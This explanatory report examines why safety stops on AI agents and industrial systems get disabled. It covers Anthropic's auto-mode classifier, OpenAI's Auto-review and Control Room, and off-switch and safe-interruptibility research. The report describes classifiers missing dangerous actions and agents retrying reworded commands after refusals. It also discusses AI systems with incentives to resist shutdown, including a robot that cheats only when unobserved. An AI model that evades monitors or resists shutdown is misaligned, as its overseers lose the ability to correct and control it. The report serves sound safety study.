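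The classifier mainly checks whether the user authorised the action. According to Anthropic, a request to clean up old branches does not authorise deleting them from a shared server, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Similarly, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the closest name, the classifier should block the cancellation, since the job may belong to someone else.

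To decide this, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision. Having less information also limits what the classifier can check. If the agent tries to cancel a job with a particular number, for example, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

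### What the slower check gained and lost

In March, Anthropic published error rates for the fast filter alone and for the two checks together:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Attempts to leak data missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| With the slower check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

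The slower check cut false stops from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless actions, which lowered f in the decision rule by a factor of about 21. It also let through more of the dangerous actions that the filter had caught, so d for overeager actions fell from about 93% to 83%. This is a good trade for a user who would otherwise turn on bypass mode, which catches almost nothing.

The 17% miss rate is very uncertain because it rests on only 52 actions, each of which an Anthropic employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. Anthropic did not publish a confidence interval, but nine misses out of 52 would give a 95% interval of about 9% to 30%. (The 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of misses out of 52, so the company may have averaged several runs.) The sample also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

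In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user might have asked the agent to tidy up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions, but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

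Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about the user's environment, after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with synthetic attacks. Anthropic reports that the classifier's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were deliberately harsher than ordinary use, so the 7% does not replace the earlier figure of 17%.

Even a low false-positive rate would be too high if every refusal ended the session. Suppose an agent takes 500 harmless actions that the classifier checks, each with an independent 0.4% chance of a false refusal. The agent will get two false refusals on average, and only about 13% of such sessions will have none. If refusals ended sessions, a user who left an agent running overnight would usually find it idle in the morning. Because the agent can continue, it normally has to make just one more attempt after a false refusal, which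 lowers c in the decision rule.

If false refusals were independent, three in a row would almost never happen by chance. When an agent does get three refusals in a row, it may be pressing on with something dangerous, or the classifier may be repeating the same mistake. According to Anthropic's documentation, such mistakes usually happen because the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, such as whether a company server can be trusted. In either case, it makes sense to ask a person, who will be less tired of prompts than someone who has answered hundreds.

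### Independent tests of the classifier

Auto mode gave much weaker protection when researchers outside Anthropic ran tests designed to be difficult. Wu and colleagues used 682 development tasks in which an agent could cause harm by simply carrying out the request. Harm occurred in 19.7% of the tasks with no approval step and in 14.8% in auto mode, a reduction of about a quarter.

They also built 102 tasks in which the user asked the agent to run a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote files. Without approval, 71.6% of these tasks ended in harm, compared with 62.7% in auto mode. The difference is only nine tasks, and each system attempted each task once, so it could be due to chance.

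These results do not directly measure Anthropic's product. Wu and colleagues ran the classifier on an OpenAI model, whereas Anthropic normally uses its own. The agent was also a different model, and the runs without approval used different software around it. But the tests point to a problem that a better model would not fully solve. The same clean-up command can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file that it reads. A classifier that judges the command by its text alone can't tell which it will delete, and neither can a person who sees only the prompt.

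Wu and colleagues also tested their own alternative, Caper. It runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and gives a short report of what changed to a second model, which allows the command or undoes it. When they replaced Claude Code's built-in classifier with Caper, keeping the same models for the work and the judging, harm in the hidden-tool tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. Without the report, Caper's judge blocked 61.8% of harmless versions of these tasks, compared with 1.0% with the report in the researchers' own software. The report can cover only what happens inside the copy, so it can't show the effect of a message sent to a real server.

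Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on requests written to leave the limits of the user's permission unclear. According to OwnYourAI's summary of the same title, the study examined 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those it should have blocked. This was largely because the agent made the changes by editing files in the project, which the classifier does not check. Anthropic's 17% miss rate came from actions that real users had refused or flagged, so the two results are compatible, but the difference shows how much the miss rate depends on the kind of request.

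### Arguments for and against replacing the prompt

The main argument for the classifier is that users were not really doing most of the review it replaces. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical systems for approving an agent's actions. In the first, a person receives five requests and reads each one. In the second, the person receives 300 and by the end approves a malicious action without looking at it. The second system nominally has more human oversight but produces the worse result.

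The classifier also gives users less reason to switch everything off. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on the website for Anthropic's Claude products, describes how Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, had already begun to build something similar. Nuro's engineers hated the prompts, but the company considered removing them too dangerous. Zhou's prototype sent each action to a small model that approved the routine 90% and passed the rest to a person. Auto mode at least substitutes another check for the prompts it removes, whereas the FAA put nothing in place of the alerts it blocked at Guam.

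It is not yet clear whether auto mode reduces bypassing. Anthropic's figures on bypass mode predate the new default, so they don't measure its effect.

One argument against auto mode is that some people do read the prompts. Anthropic acknowledged in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. These people don't show up in averages such as the testers' 13.6%. Their care is likely to matter most where a mistake would be worst, and Anthropic still recommends that users review changes to important live systems themselves. Some customers do, including Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, who told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode and checks each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure.

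This arrangement relies on users to notice when the risks have increased and change the mode. Programmers may underestimate these risks, as the German machine operators seem to have done.

Auto mode may also discourage useful questions. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to ask what the user wants. But most of the misses in Anthropic's data involved a mistake about what the user had authorised, and a question at the start might have prevented some of them.

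Another concern is that Anthropic makes both the agent and the classifier and publishes most of the evidence in their favour. It benefits when customers let agents run for longer, while customers bear most of the damage the agents cause. Anthropic loses business if its product gets a reputation for deleting databases, so its s in the decision rule is not zero. Outside checks on its figures would still be valuable.

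Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, discussed auto mode in a post of 8 August, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026). He agreed with the company that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it would have missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study. He also asked for more independent confirmation that it resists prompt injection. He would rather run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could cause harm.

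The evidence supports replacing prompts that users would otherwise click through or switch off, but not removing a careful reviewer from work in which one bad command would be a disaster. Claude Code users can write rules that require a prompt for particular actions even in auto mode. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, the manager of the platform engineering team has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

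### The new default

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had already chosen another mode kept it, though Claude Code could ask them once whether to switch. Customers on Enterprise plans and those who use Claude through cloud providers still had to turn auto mode on. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week, again for Pro, Max and Team plans.

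By 12 November, interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Automated runs and a configuration for American health data still started with manual approval. Companies can choose a different default for their staff or turn auto mode off.

Many people never change a default, as the Mazda speed warnings in the last section suggest. Under the new default, someone who installs Claude Code may never see the frequent prompts that led earlier users to bypass them.

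Anthropic has also made auto mode easier to reach than bypass mode. A user who approves actions manually can switch to auto mode by choosing an option in the prompt for a shell command. To use bypass mode, the user must enable it before the session starts and accept a warning, though only the first time. But users can make bypass mode their default, so it can stay on long after the task that seemed to need it.

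### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable but narrower feature called Auto-review. By default, Codex runs commands in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits which files they can change and blocks internet access. Wu and colleagues explain that Auto-review checks only requests to go beyond the sandbox. It therefore makes fewer decisions, but it would not catch an agent that deletes the user's source code inside the permitted folder. It would not have checked most of the harmful actions in their tests.

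Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to compare the products' resistance to prompt injection in July 2026. Anthropic reported that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the result, so the 5.83% figure may already have been out of date.

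The test is better evidence about the underlying models than about the systems that check their actions. Without such a check, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, or less than once in 720 attempts, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when it had full access to the computer, and Auto-review cut that rate by more than two-thirds.

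## When an AI system has its own reason to avoid being stopped

In the cases described so far, people disabled the stop. A false stop can also keep an AI system from reaching its goal. If the system can influence whether the stop works, it faces much the same decision as the people who disabled alarms and interlocks. Two papers from 2016 proposed ways to remove this conflict between the goal and the stop. "The Off-Switch Game" proposed making the system uncertain about what people want, so that a stop gives it useful information. "Safely Interruptible Agents" proposed changing how the system learns, so that stops do not affect what it learns. Both methods depend on assumptions that real systems may not meet.

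An AI system can have a reason to avoid being stopped even without a survival instinct, because being stopped may keep it from achieving its goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's standard example is a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee, which it can't do if someone switches it off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) notes that some leading AI systems appear to resist shutdown in some situations, but that the evidence is still highly limited.

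### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a game between a robot and a person who can switch it off. The robot is considering an action that has the value U to the person. It does not know U, but its goal is to make the outcome as good for the person as possible. It has three choices:

1. *Act* without asking, for example by first disabling the switch. The outcome is worth U.
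2. *Switch itself off*. The outcome is worth 0.
3. *Wait*, after telling the person what it plans to do. The person either allows the action, which is worth U, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

Let π(U) be the probability that the person allows an action of value U, and let E stand for the average over all the values that the robot considers possible. Waiting is then at least as good as acting when

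E[U·π(U)] ≥ E[U]

For the robot to wait, the left side must also be at least 0, the value of switching itself off.

If a robot waits for a decision from a person who never makes a mistake, that person will allow every good action and stop every bad one. Waiting is therefore never worse than acting right away, and it is better if the robot thinks the action could turn out good or bad, even if it is very confident that the action is good.

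### How many false stops the robot can tolerate

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. Acting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. Waiting for the decision of a person who never errs is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average, because the person stops the action whenever it would lose 50.

Now suppose the person stops bad actions with probability d and good ones with probability f. Waiting is worth

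0.9 × 10 × (1 − f) − 0.1 × 50 × (1 − d) = 4 + 5d − 9f

This is at least 4 when 5d ≥ 9f. If the person catches 90% of bad actions, the system does at least as well by waiting, provided the person stops no more than half of the good ones.

The condition has the same form as the decision rule for people, p·d·s·H > (1 − p)·f·c. In this case, p is 0.1, the harm H is 50 and the loss c from a false stop is 10. The share s is 1 because the robot's goal includes all of the harm to the person.

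A limit of one false stop in every two good actions is generous, but it depends on a high base rate. If bad actions are rarer, the limit falls quickly:

| Chance that the action is bad | Highest f at which waiting pays, if d is 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 4.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.45% |

The limit also falls if the reviewer misses more of the bad actions. If the reviewer caught the same share as Anthropic's testers (13.6%), the 50% in the first row would drop to about 7.6%. A stop that acts at random, so that d equals f, would never be worth waiting for in this example.

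The probability in the table's first column is the robot's own estimate, so an overconfident robot tolerates fewer false stops than it should. A robot that is certain its action is good won't tolerate even one false stop in a million. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that a robot with no uncertainty will disable its switch when the person's judgement is imperfect.

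It is sometimes right for an AI system not to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the child an off switch. Designers also can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. A robot that is more uncertain than the evidence justifies will wait more readily, but it will also make worse choices about what to propose.

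### A goal that leaves out the harm

The robot in the game has the person's interests as its goal. Designers often give a system a narrower goal, such as finishing a task, with no penalty for damage to anything else. In the decision rule, s is then 0, because the system gains nothing when the person stops a bad action. It still loses 10 each time they stop a good one, so it does best with no stop at all. If it also gets its 10 for finishing a task harmfully, it loses from correct stops too. It is then in the same position as the machine operators who needed to work with the guard open.

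Thorstad objects that many arguments about shutdown consider only one goal at a time. A system may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and whether it resists a stop depends on how it weighs them. In the example, if the person catches 90% of bad actions and wrongly stops 5% of good ones, any system that counts at least a tenth of the harm does better by waiting. But nobody can yet measure such a weight in a trained model, so this doesn't give designers much reassurance.

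### If the system's beliefs are wrong

Uncertainty about what people want helps only if the correct answer is among the possibilities the system considers. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which the correct answer is missing. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider theory behind the off-switch game. In the example, a system is uncertain about one fact about a person's preferences, and there is a 10% chance that its programmers made a sign error in the formula it uses to score outcomes. If the fact turns out one way, which has a 50% chance, a certain action is worth −50 to the person, but the faulty formula scores it at +54.

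In these 5% of cases the system takes the action even if the person orders it to shut down. The system could learn only about the uncertain fact from the order, and the faulty formula gives the action a good score whichever way that fact turns out. The average loss is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the person would be better off without the system.

Carey then tried several repairs:

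- The programmers can make the system obey every shutdown order automatically. This works if the system can't avoid the situations in which the person can give the order. If it can, the faulty version avoids them.
- They can give the system a large reward for shutting down. It then shuts down even when it is working properly, which makes it useless.
- They can compensate the system for shutting down with exactly what it would have earned by continuing. The outcome then depends on a trivial difference. If it costs the system a little to avoid the button, it leaves the button alone, but if it gains a little, for example by using the button's parts for something else, it avoids it.

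People need a shutdown button most when something else in the system has gone wrong. Carey therefore argued that the button should depend only on a small, simple module that engineers can check thoroughly, and that the system should have no incentive to remove it. The examples don't show how often such errors occur, but Chernobyl's designers also relied on an emergency shutdown that worked only if other conditions were normal.

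The system may also misunderstand the person. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of an AI assistant deciding whether to book a hotel. The hotel's value to the user is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 40.5 on average if the assistant always learns the user's true preference. If more than about 1.2% of the answers mislead the assistant, because it mishears them or the user isn't honest, it does better by booking without asking.

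The same threshold applies to the off-switch example, with different numbers. The booking has a 10% chance of being bad, with an average harm of 5, and a 90% chance of being good, with an average value of 45. Asking is therefore worthwhile when 0.5d ≥ 40.5f, where d is the chance that a bad booking is stopped and f is the chance that a good one is. This leaves very little room for false stops. Neth adds that even perfectly reliable answers may not be enough to make asking worthwhile. Some theories of rational choice give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and a system that followed one of them could sometimes do better, by its own standards, if it avoided information.

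### If the person sees less than the system

In the original game, the person knows exactly what the action is worth. Garber, Subramani and colleagues dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) and found that a system can have a reason to bypass even a perfectly rational person whose goals it shares.

In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is for the old or the new version. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these values, and not running it is worth 0:

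| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user can't tell which code it has. The user's best policy is then to allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on 1.0, which averages (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs old code immediately and waits only when it has new code. The user then knows that any request is for new code, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75.

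The assistant and the user receive the same payoff, so the assistant does not gain at the user's expense here. But a user who wanted a say in every action would lose it. Giving the user more information can make the assistant wait less often, as Garber and colleagues showed with another example. Partial communication between the two can have the same effect. Always waiting is sure to be among the best strategies only if the assistant can tell the user everything it has observed, and most permission prompts convey far less than that.

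*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes instead to rank deferring to people and keeping the switch working above the task. It claims to prove that a system designed this way defers in one round of this game. The drawback is that, in the file example, a system that always waits gets 1 instead of 1.75.

### If waiting has a cost

The original game also lasts only one round, and asking the person causes no loss. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, point out that a system that would otherwise keep operating loses all its future opportunities when it shuts down. This raises c, the loss from a false stop. If asking causes a loss k each time, the condition in the example becomes 5d ≥ 9f + k. For a coding agent whose user is away, k can be large even if the user later makes the right decision.

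Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) proves that a system of this kind will shut down when it should if four conditions hold. One is that the person never asks for a shutdown when none is needed, so f has to be 0. A system might behave well without meeting all four conditions, but none of the stops in the earlier cases came close to a false-positive rate of zero.

### How interruptions can distort learning

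The robot in the off-switch game works out in advance whether to wait. Many AI systems instead learn by trial and error from rewards (*reinforcement learning*), and they can learn to avoid being stopped without reasoning about it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, the operator has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. This lowers the average reward for outdoor work to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though its designers consider the outdoor work more important.

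Orseau and Armstrong wanted the robot to learn as though nobody would ever interrupt it again, and they call an agent that does this *safely interruptible*. In their design, an interruption temporarily replaces the robot's chosen action with another, such as standing still. Whether this distorts what the robot learns depends on its learning method.

*Q-learning* and *Sarsa* are two standard methods. Both keep an estimate, Q, of the long-term reward from each action in each situation. After each step, they move the estimate towards the reward just received plus the estimated value of what comes next, with future rewards counting for less. They differ in how they estimate that next value:

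- Q-learning uses the best action available in the next situation, whether or not the robot then takes it.
- Sarsa uses the action that the robot actually takes next.

If the operator interrupts the robot in the next situation, Q-learning still updates its estimate using the best action there, so the interruption does not lower the estimate. Sarsa uses the action the robot was forced to take, so its estimate falls.

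In a small example from the paper, a robot can take one of two routes. The first gives a reward of 1 at every step but passes through a place where an operator can interrupt the robot. The second avoids that place but gives a reward of only 0.9 at every step. If each reward counts half as much as the one before, the first route is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 without interruptions, and the second is worth 1.8. If the operator interrupts at least half the time, the first route's value falls below 1.75. Sarsa therefore learns to take the second route, while Q-learning continues to choose the first.

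Sarsa needs only a small change to become safely interruptible. When the operator interrupts the robot, the modified version ignores the forced action and updates its estimate with an action the robot would have chosen itself. Orseau and Armstrong also proved a similar result for an idealised agent that no real computer could run. They offered it as a counterexample to the claim that a highly intelligent agent must resist being switched off.

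### What safe interruptibility does not cover

The result assumes that the designers have given the robot the correct rewards. A safely interruptible robot learns nothing from being stopped, so if its rewards favour a harmful action, it will try the action again after every interruption. The robot in the off-switch game would treat the same stop as evidence that the action was bad.

The proof for Q-learning and the modified Sarsa also requires the robot to try every action in every situation again and again, and to be able to get from any situation to any other, so it does not cover a robot that can cause permanent damage. The stop also has to fail occasionally during training, because a robot that was always interrupted at the same point would never learn what its actions there lead to. These failures become rarer over time, but under one schedule that the proof allows, up to about 7% of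 attempts to stop the robot could still fail after a million steps. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether the stop could become reliable faster and how to handle planned interruptions, which a robot should prepare for, for example by finishing a delicate job first.

Ignoring interruptions can also make a robot ignore other things. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) describes robots trained in two simulated worlds. In one, a robot could disable its off switch on the way to a goal. In the other, it could get a small reward by drinking whisky, which made many of its later actions random.

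| Learning method | Disabled the off switch | Drank the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, modified to ignore forced actions | No | Yes |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

Both the off switch and the whisky replaced the robot's chosen action with another. A robot using a method that ignored such replacements did not interfere with the switch, but it also did not learn that the whisky was harmful.

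*Evolution strategies* try many versions of a robot's behaviour and keep those that earn the most reward, however they earn it. In a third experiment, a supervisor tested the robot in a simulation and stopped it in the real task if it had cheated in the simulation. Evolution strategies produced a robot that behaved well in the simulation and cheated in the real task. Q-learning produced one that cheated in both, so the supervisor caught it every time. The Q-learning robot earned less reward, but Langlois and Everitt considered it arguably preferable because the supervisor could see from its behaviour that the rewards were wrong.

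It is uncertain how far this applies to current AI agents. Developers commonly train language models with *policy-gradient* methods, which directly adjust the probability of each action according to the reward that follows. According to *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which introduced the off-switch and whisky worlds, these methods are not safely interruptible in their standard form. A simple modification sometimes fixes this, as it does for Sarsa, but Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether such a modification was possible for every method of this kind.

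## Ways to keep an AI system's stops switched on

Even if an AI system never resists a stop, the people who run it may switch the stop off. Developers can make this less likely by reducing the number of false stops or the loss from each one. Companies can restrict bypasses and test whether people are still paying attention, and lawmakers can make stops compulsory. Most of these remedies deal with false stops and do much less to protect a stop that is correct but very expensive, such as OpenAI's decisions in 2026 to halt the training of its most advanced models.

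### Fewer false stops

Some of the best evidence comes from hospital heart monitors. Harvey (2023), in *A new algorithm for an old problem*, cites estimates that 68% to 99% of their alarms are false or need no action. In a trial that Whalen and colleagues published in 2014, Boston Medical Center cut the audible alarms on a cardiac unit by 89%, from an average of 87,823 a week to 9,967. An alarm had been sounding somewhere on the unit about every seven seconds, and afterwards one sounded about once a minute. Becker's Hospital Review's *Boston Medical Center reduces cardiac unit alarms by 89%* lists four changes:

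- The staff widened the default heart-rate limits, so that smaller deviations no longer set off an alarm.
- They raised heart-rate alarms from "warning" to "crisis" status.
- They added an audible alarm for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm.
- They adjusted the limits for individual patients.

Widening an alarm's limits raises its threshold, which can let real dangers through. The hospital attributed no adverse events to the changes, but a trial on one unit could easily miss a small increase in a rare harm. James Piepenbrink, the hospital's director of clinical engineering, said staff responded to more of the alarms because every alarm that still sounded needed action, according to PatientCareLink's *Boston Medical Center Tackles Alarm Fatigue and Noise*. This was his impression, not a measurement, but the hospital was confident enough to extend the programme to all its adult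 general medical and surgical units.

A smaller reduction in alarms may not help. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* reports on an intensive care unit that cut targeted alarms by 24% and gave its nurses extra training. Neither the nurses' attitudes to alarms nor their alarm fatigue improved.

Arithmetic may explain the difference. Suppose that 90 of every 100 alarms are false, and that a hospital removes only false ones. A 24% cut leaves 76 alarms, of which 66 are false, so the share of false alarms falls only from 90% to 87%. An 89% cut leaves 11 alarms, of which one is false. Nurses would hardly notice the smaller cut, but after the larger one they could expect most alarms to be real.

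Few hospitals seem to have repeated Boston's success. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* (Shah and Senapati, 2026) still treats alarm fatigue as a leading monitoring failure.

Coding agents have a close equivalent to adjusting the limits for each patient. By default, the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode trusts only the code repository the user is working in, so it may treat an upload to the company's own server as a leak. Users can give it a list of the servers and services they trust. This removes false stops without making the classifier more lenient towards unknown servers, although a careless user could put too much on the list.

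The classifier's errors also depend on the information it receives. Anthropic tried a version that received only the agent's actions and not the user's messages. That version missed the fewest dangers, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

### Voting among detectors

A designer can also require several detectors to agree before the stop acts. Suppose that each of three detectors misses 1% of dangers and fires on 1% of harmless actions, and that their errors are independent. If the stop acts when at least two of them fire, it makes a mistake only when at least two are wrong at once. The probability of this is

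3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298, or about 0.03%.

The same figure applies to both missed dangers and false stops. The next table shows how different voting rules handle the million actions from the first section, 100 of which are dangerous.

| The stop acts when | Dangers missed | False stops | Share of stops that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single detector fires | 1 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Any of three fires | Almost 0 | 29,698 | 0.3% |
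| At least two of three fire | 0.03 | 298 | 25% |
| All three fire | 3 | 1 | 99% |

Requiring all three to fire gives the fewest false stops, but it is not the best rule for everyone together. At the costs used earlier, $1,000,000 for a missed danger and $10 for a false stop, it saves about $3,000 in false stops compared with a two-out-of-three vote but loses about $3 million in missed dangers.

These results depend on the detectors making unrelated mistakes. Three pressure sensors connected to the same blocked pipe will all give the same wrong reading, so a vote among them is no more reliable than one sensor. If all three detectors share a tenth of their errors, the two-out-of-three error rate rises from 0.03% to about 0.12%. If they share half, it rises to about 0.51%, which is only about half the error rate of a single detector.

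AI classifiers are likely to share many errors, because they often learn from much the same data and a developer may give them the same instructions and the same information about each action. In auto mode, for example, the fast filter and the slower check use the same model and receive the same messages and actions, and only the final instruction differs. If the model wrongly classifies an action as authorised by the user, running it again may well produce the same answer.

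Even people and classifiers tend to miss the same things. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, the testers blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. They stopped six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, but would have stopped about 16 if their errors had been unrelated to the classifier's. Some commands were evidently harder for both to recognise as dangerous.

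Detectors are more likely to make different mistakes if they check different inputs. Anthropic uses a separate program to scan the files and web pages that an agent reads and warn the agent about text that looks like planted instructions. The classifier that checks the agent's actions never receives that text, so it can't be misled by it directly. An attacker has to get past the scan and then make the agent take an action that the classifier still accepts as authorised.

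OpenAI also combines different kinds of evidence. As OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains, simple detectors inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. Because the systems work in sequence rather than voting, the later ones can correct a false alarm but can't find a danger that the first detectors missed.

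Better detection also costs money even when nothing goes wrong. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. A company under pressure to save money could switch the monitoring off even if it never produced a false alarm.

### Cheaper false stops

The total nuisance depends on how many false stops there are and how much time each one wastes. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 harmless actions a day that the classifier has to check. It would get 85 false stops a day with the fast filter, which has a false-positive rate of 8.5%, and four with both checks together, which have a rate of 0.4%. Suppose also that halting the agent delays its work by 20 minutes on average, until someone returns to restart it, while refusing a single action delays it by ten seconds, because the agent can try another way.

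| Response | 85 false stops a day | 4 false stops a day |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the agent | 28 hours | 80 minutes |
| Refuse one action | 14 minutes | 40 seconds |

If the agent halted after each of the 85 false stops, it would lose more than 24 hours. Either improvement makes the stops bearable, but in this example the milder response cuts the lost time by a factor of 120, compared with about 21 for the more accurate classifier.

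Auto mode refuses the action and lets the agent continue. Its response is milder when an agent has handed part of its task to a second agent. The classifier reviews what the second agent did before the results go back, and if it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning but does not discard the results.

The safeguards for Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September 2026, can pause a task. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may then have to review the action before the task continues. A task run through OpenAI's programming interface stops instead. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the safeguards will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. The pause brings back the permission prompt, but only for actions that the monitoring has flagged, so users should see far fewer prompts.

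A mild response also gives the agent more chances to do something dangerous. Auto mode missed 17% of the overeager actions in Anthropic's March test. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, an agent that tried up to three times would get through 43% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because the classifier will often treat similar commands the same way. But an agent that rewords its command after each refusal may eventually find a version that the classifier allows.

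Refusing one action is therefore safe only if the agent usually accepts the refusal. OpenAI tested whether its models do this by starting them just after Auto-review had refused an action. A model passed if it ended the task or looked for a safer alternative, and failed if it retried a similar command or used a weakness in the settings to avoid the review. OpenAI reports that Astra never tried to get around the review. However, OpenAI ran the test itself, and its models may behave differently in situations the test did not cover.

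### Stopping one job without stopping the rest

Some dangers call for a complete halt. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a system that can halt one research job while the others continue, which OpenAI's *Control Room* describes. According to Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, it works in these steps:

1. A researcher starts a job, which receives an identification number from Control Room. If the job involves AI agents, OpenAI requires an approved *safety case*, a documented argument that the job is safe enough to run.
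2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends its number to the software that runs the model.
3. That software checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If a monitoring system has ordered a stop, Control Room marks the job as terminated, and the software refuses all its further requests.

The job's own code may keep running, but it gets nothing more from the model. So the stop does not depend on code that each research team writes and often changes. A researcher who finds the stop inconvenient can't remove it by editing the job, whereas the workers in German factories could bypass a guard with a spare actuator.

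The halt takes up to 35 seconds, because the software briefly stores recent permissions to avoid overloading Control Room. Those 35 seconds start only after a person or a system has decided to stop the job. Under the procedure that OpenAI described in August, the monitoring system was meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. The staff it paged then had 30 minutes to show that the most serious kind of alert was false, and if they couldn't, they were expected to pause the activity. An agent could therefore run for almost an hour before anyone stopped it, which is enough time to do a lot of damage.

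The 30-minute deadline is still a useful rule because uncertainty leads to a pause. On Deepwater Horizon, by contrast, the general alarm stayed silent until an officer sounded it, so uncertainty delayed the alarm.

Control Room also refuses every request when it breaks down, so a fault in it would falsely stop all of OpenAI's research. If it were unavailable 0.1% of the time, research would stop for almost nine hours a year. Researchers would probably tolerate that, but frequent breakdowns would create pressure to bypass the system. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has not published how often it uses Control Room to stop jobs, or how many of those stops followed a false alert.

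### Controlled bypass

Sometimes people have a good reason to bypass a stop. Process plants such as refineries have to take protections out of service to test and repair them, so their standards include rules for managing bypasses, with IEC 61511 covering automatic safety systems and ISA-18.2 covering alarms. A strict version of this practice has five parts, and earlier cases show what happens without them.

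| Part | A case where it was missing |
|---|---|
| Written reason | The FAA could not explain the specific reason for the inhibition at Guam |
| Time limit | The "temporary" inhibition at Guam lasted two and a half years |
| Substitute protection | Uber switched off Volvo's emergency braking without fully replacing it |
| Log | In 2009 nobody on Deepwater Horizon could explain which alarms were overridden or why |
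| Approval by someone who does not gain from continuing | Managers at German firms tolerated defeated guards that made production faster |

Independent approval is the hardest part to get right. Additional approvers help only if they have different interests. Three FAA offices had a part in inhibiting the warning system at Guam, but none of their staff would be on an aircraft that the system failed to warn about.

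A time limit on a bypass is much easier to set, because nobody has to judge whether the reason for the bypass is good enough. The stop switches back on automatically when the time runs out, as emergency braking does in new cars at every start, and anyone who still wants the bypass has to ask again.

Too much paperwork can lead people to bypass a stop without approval. German workers needed only about 12 minutes on average to defeat a machine guard, so workers will use a spare actuator rather than follow an official procedure that takes a day. Designers therefore need to first assess why people want the bypass, as the standard for machine guards requires, and remove the reason where they can.

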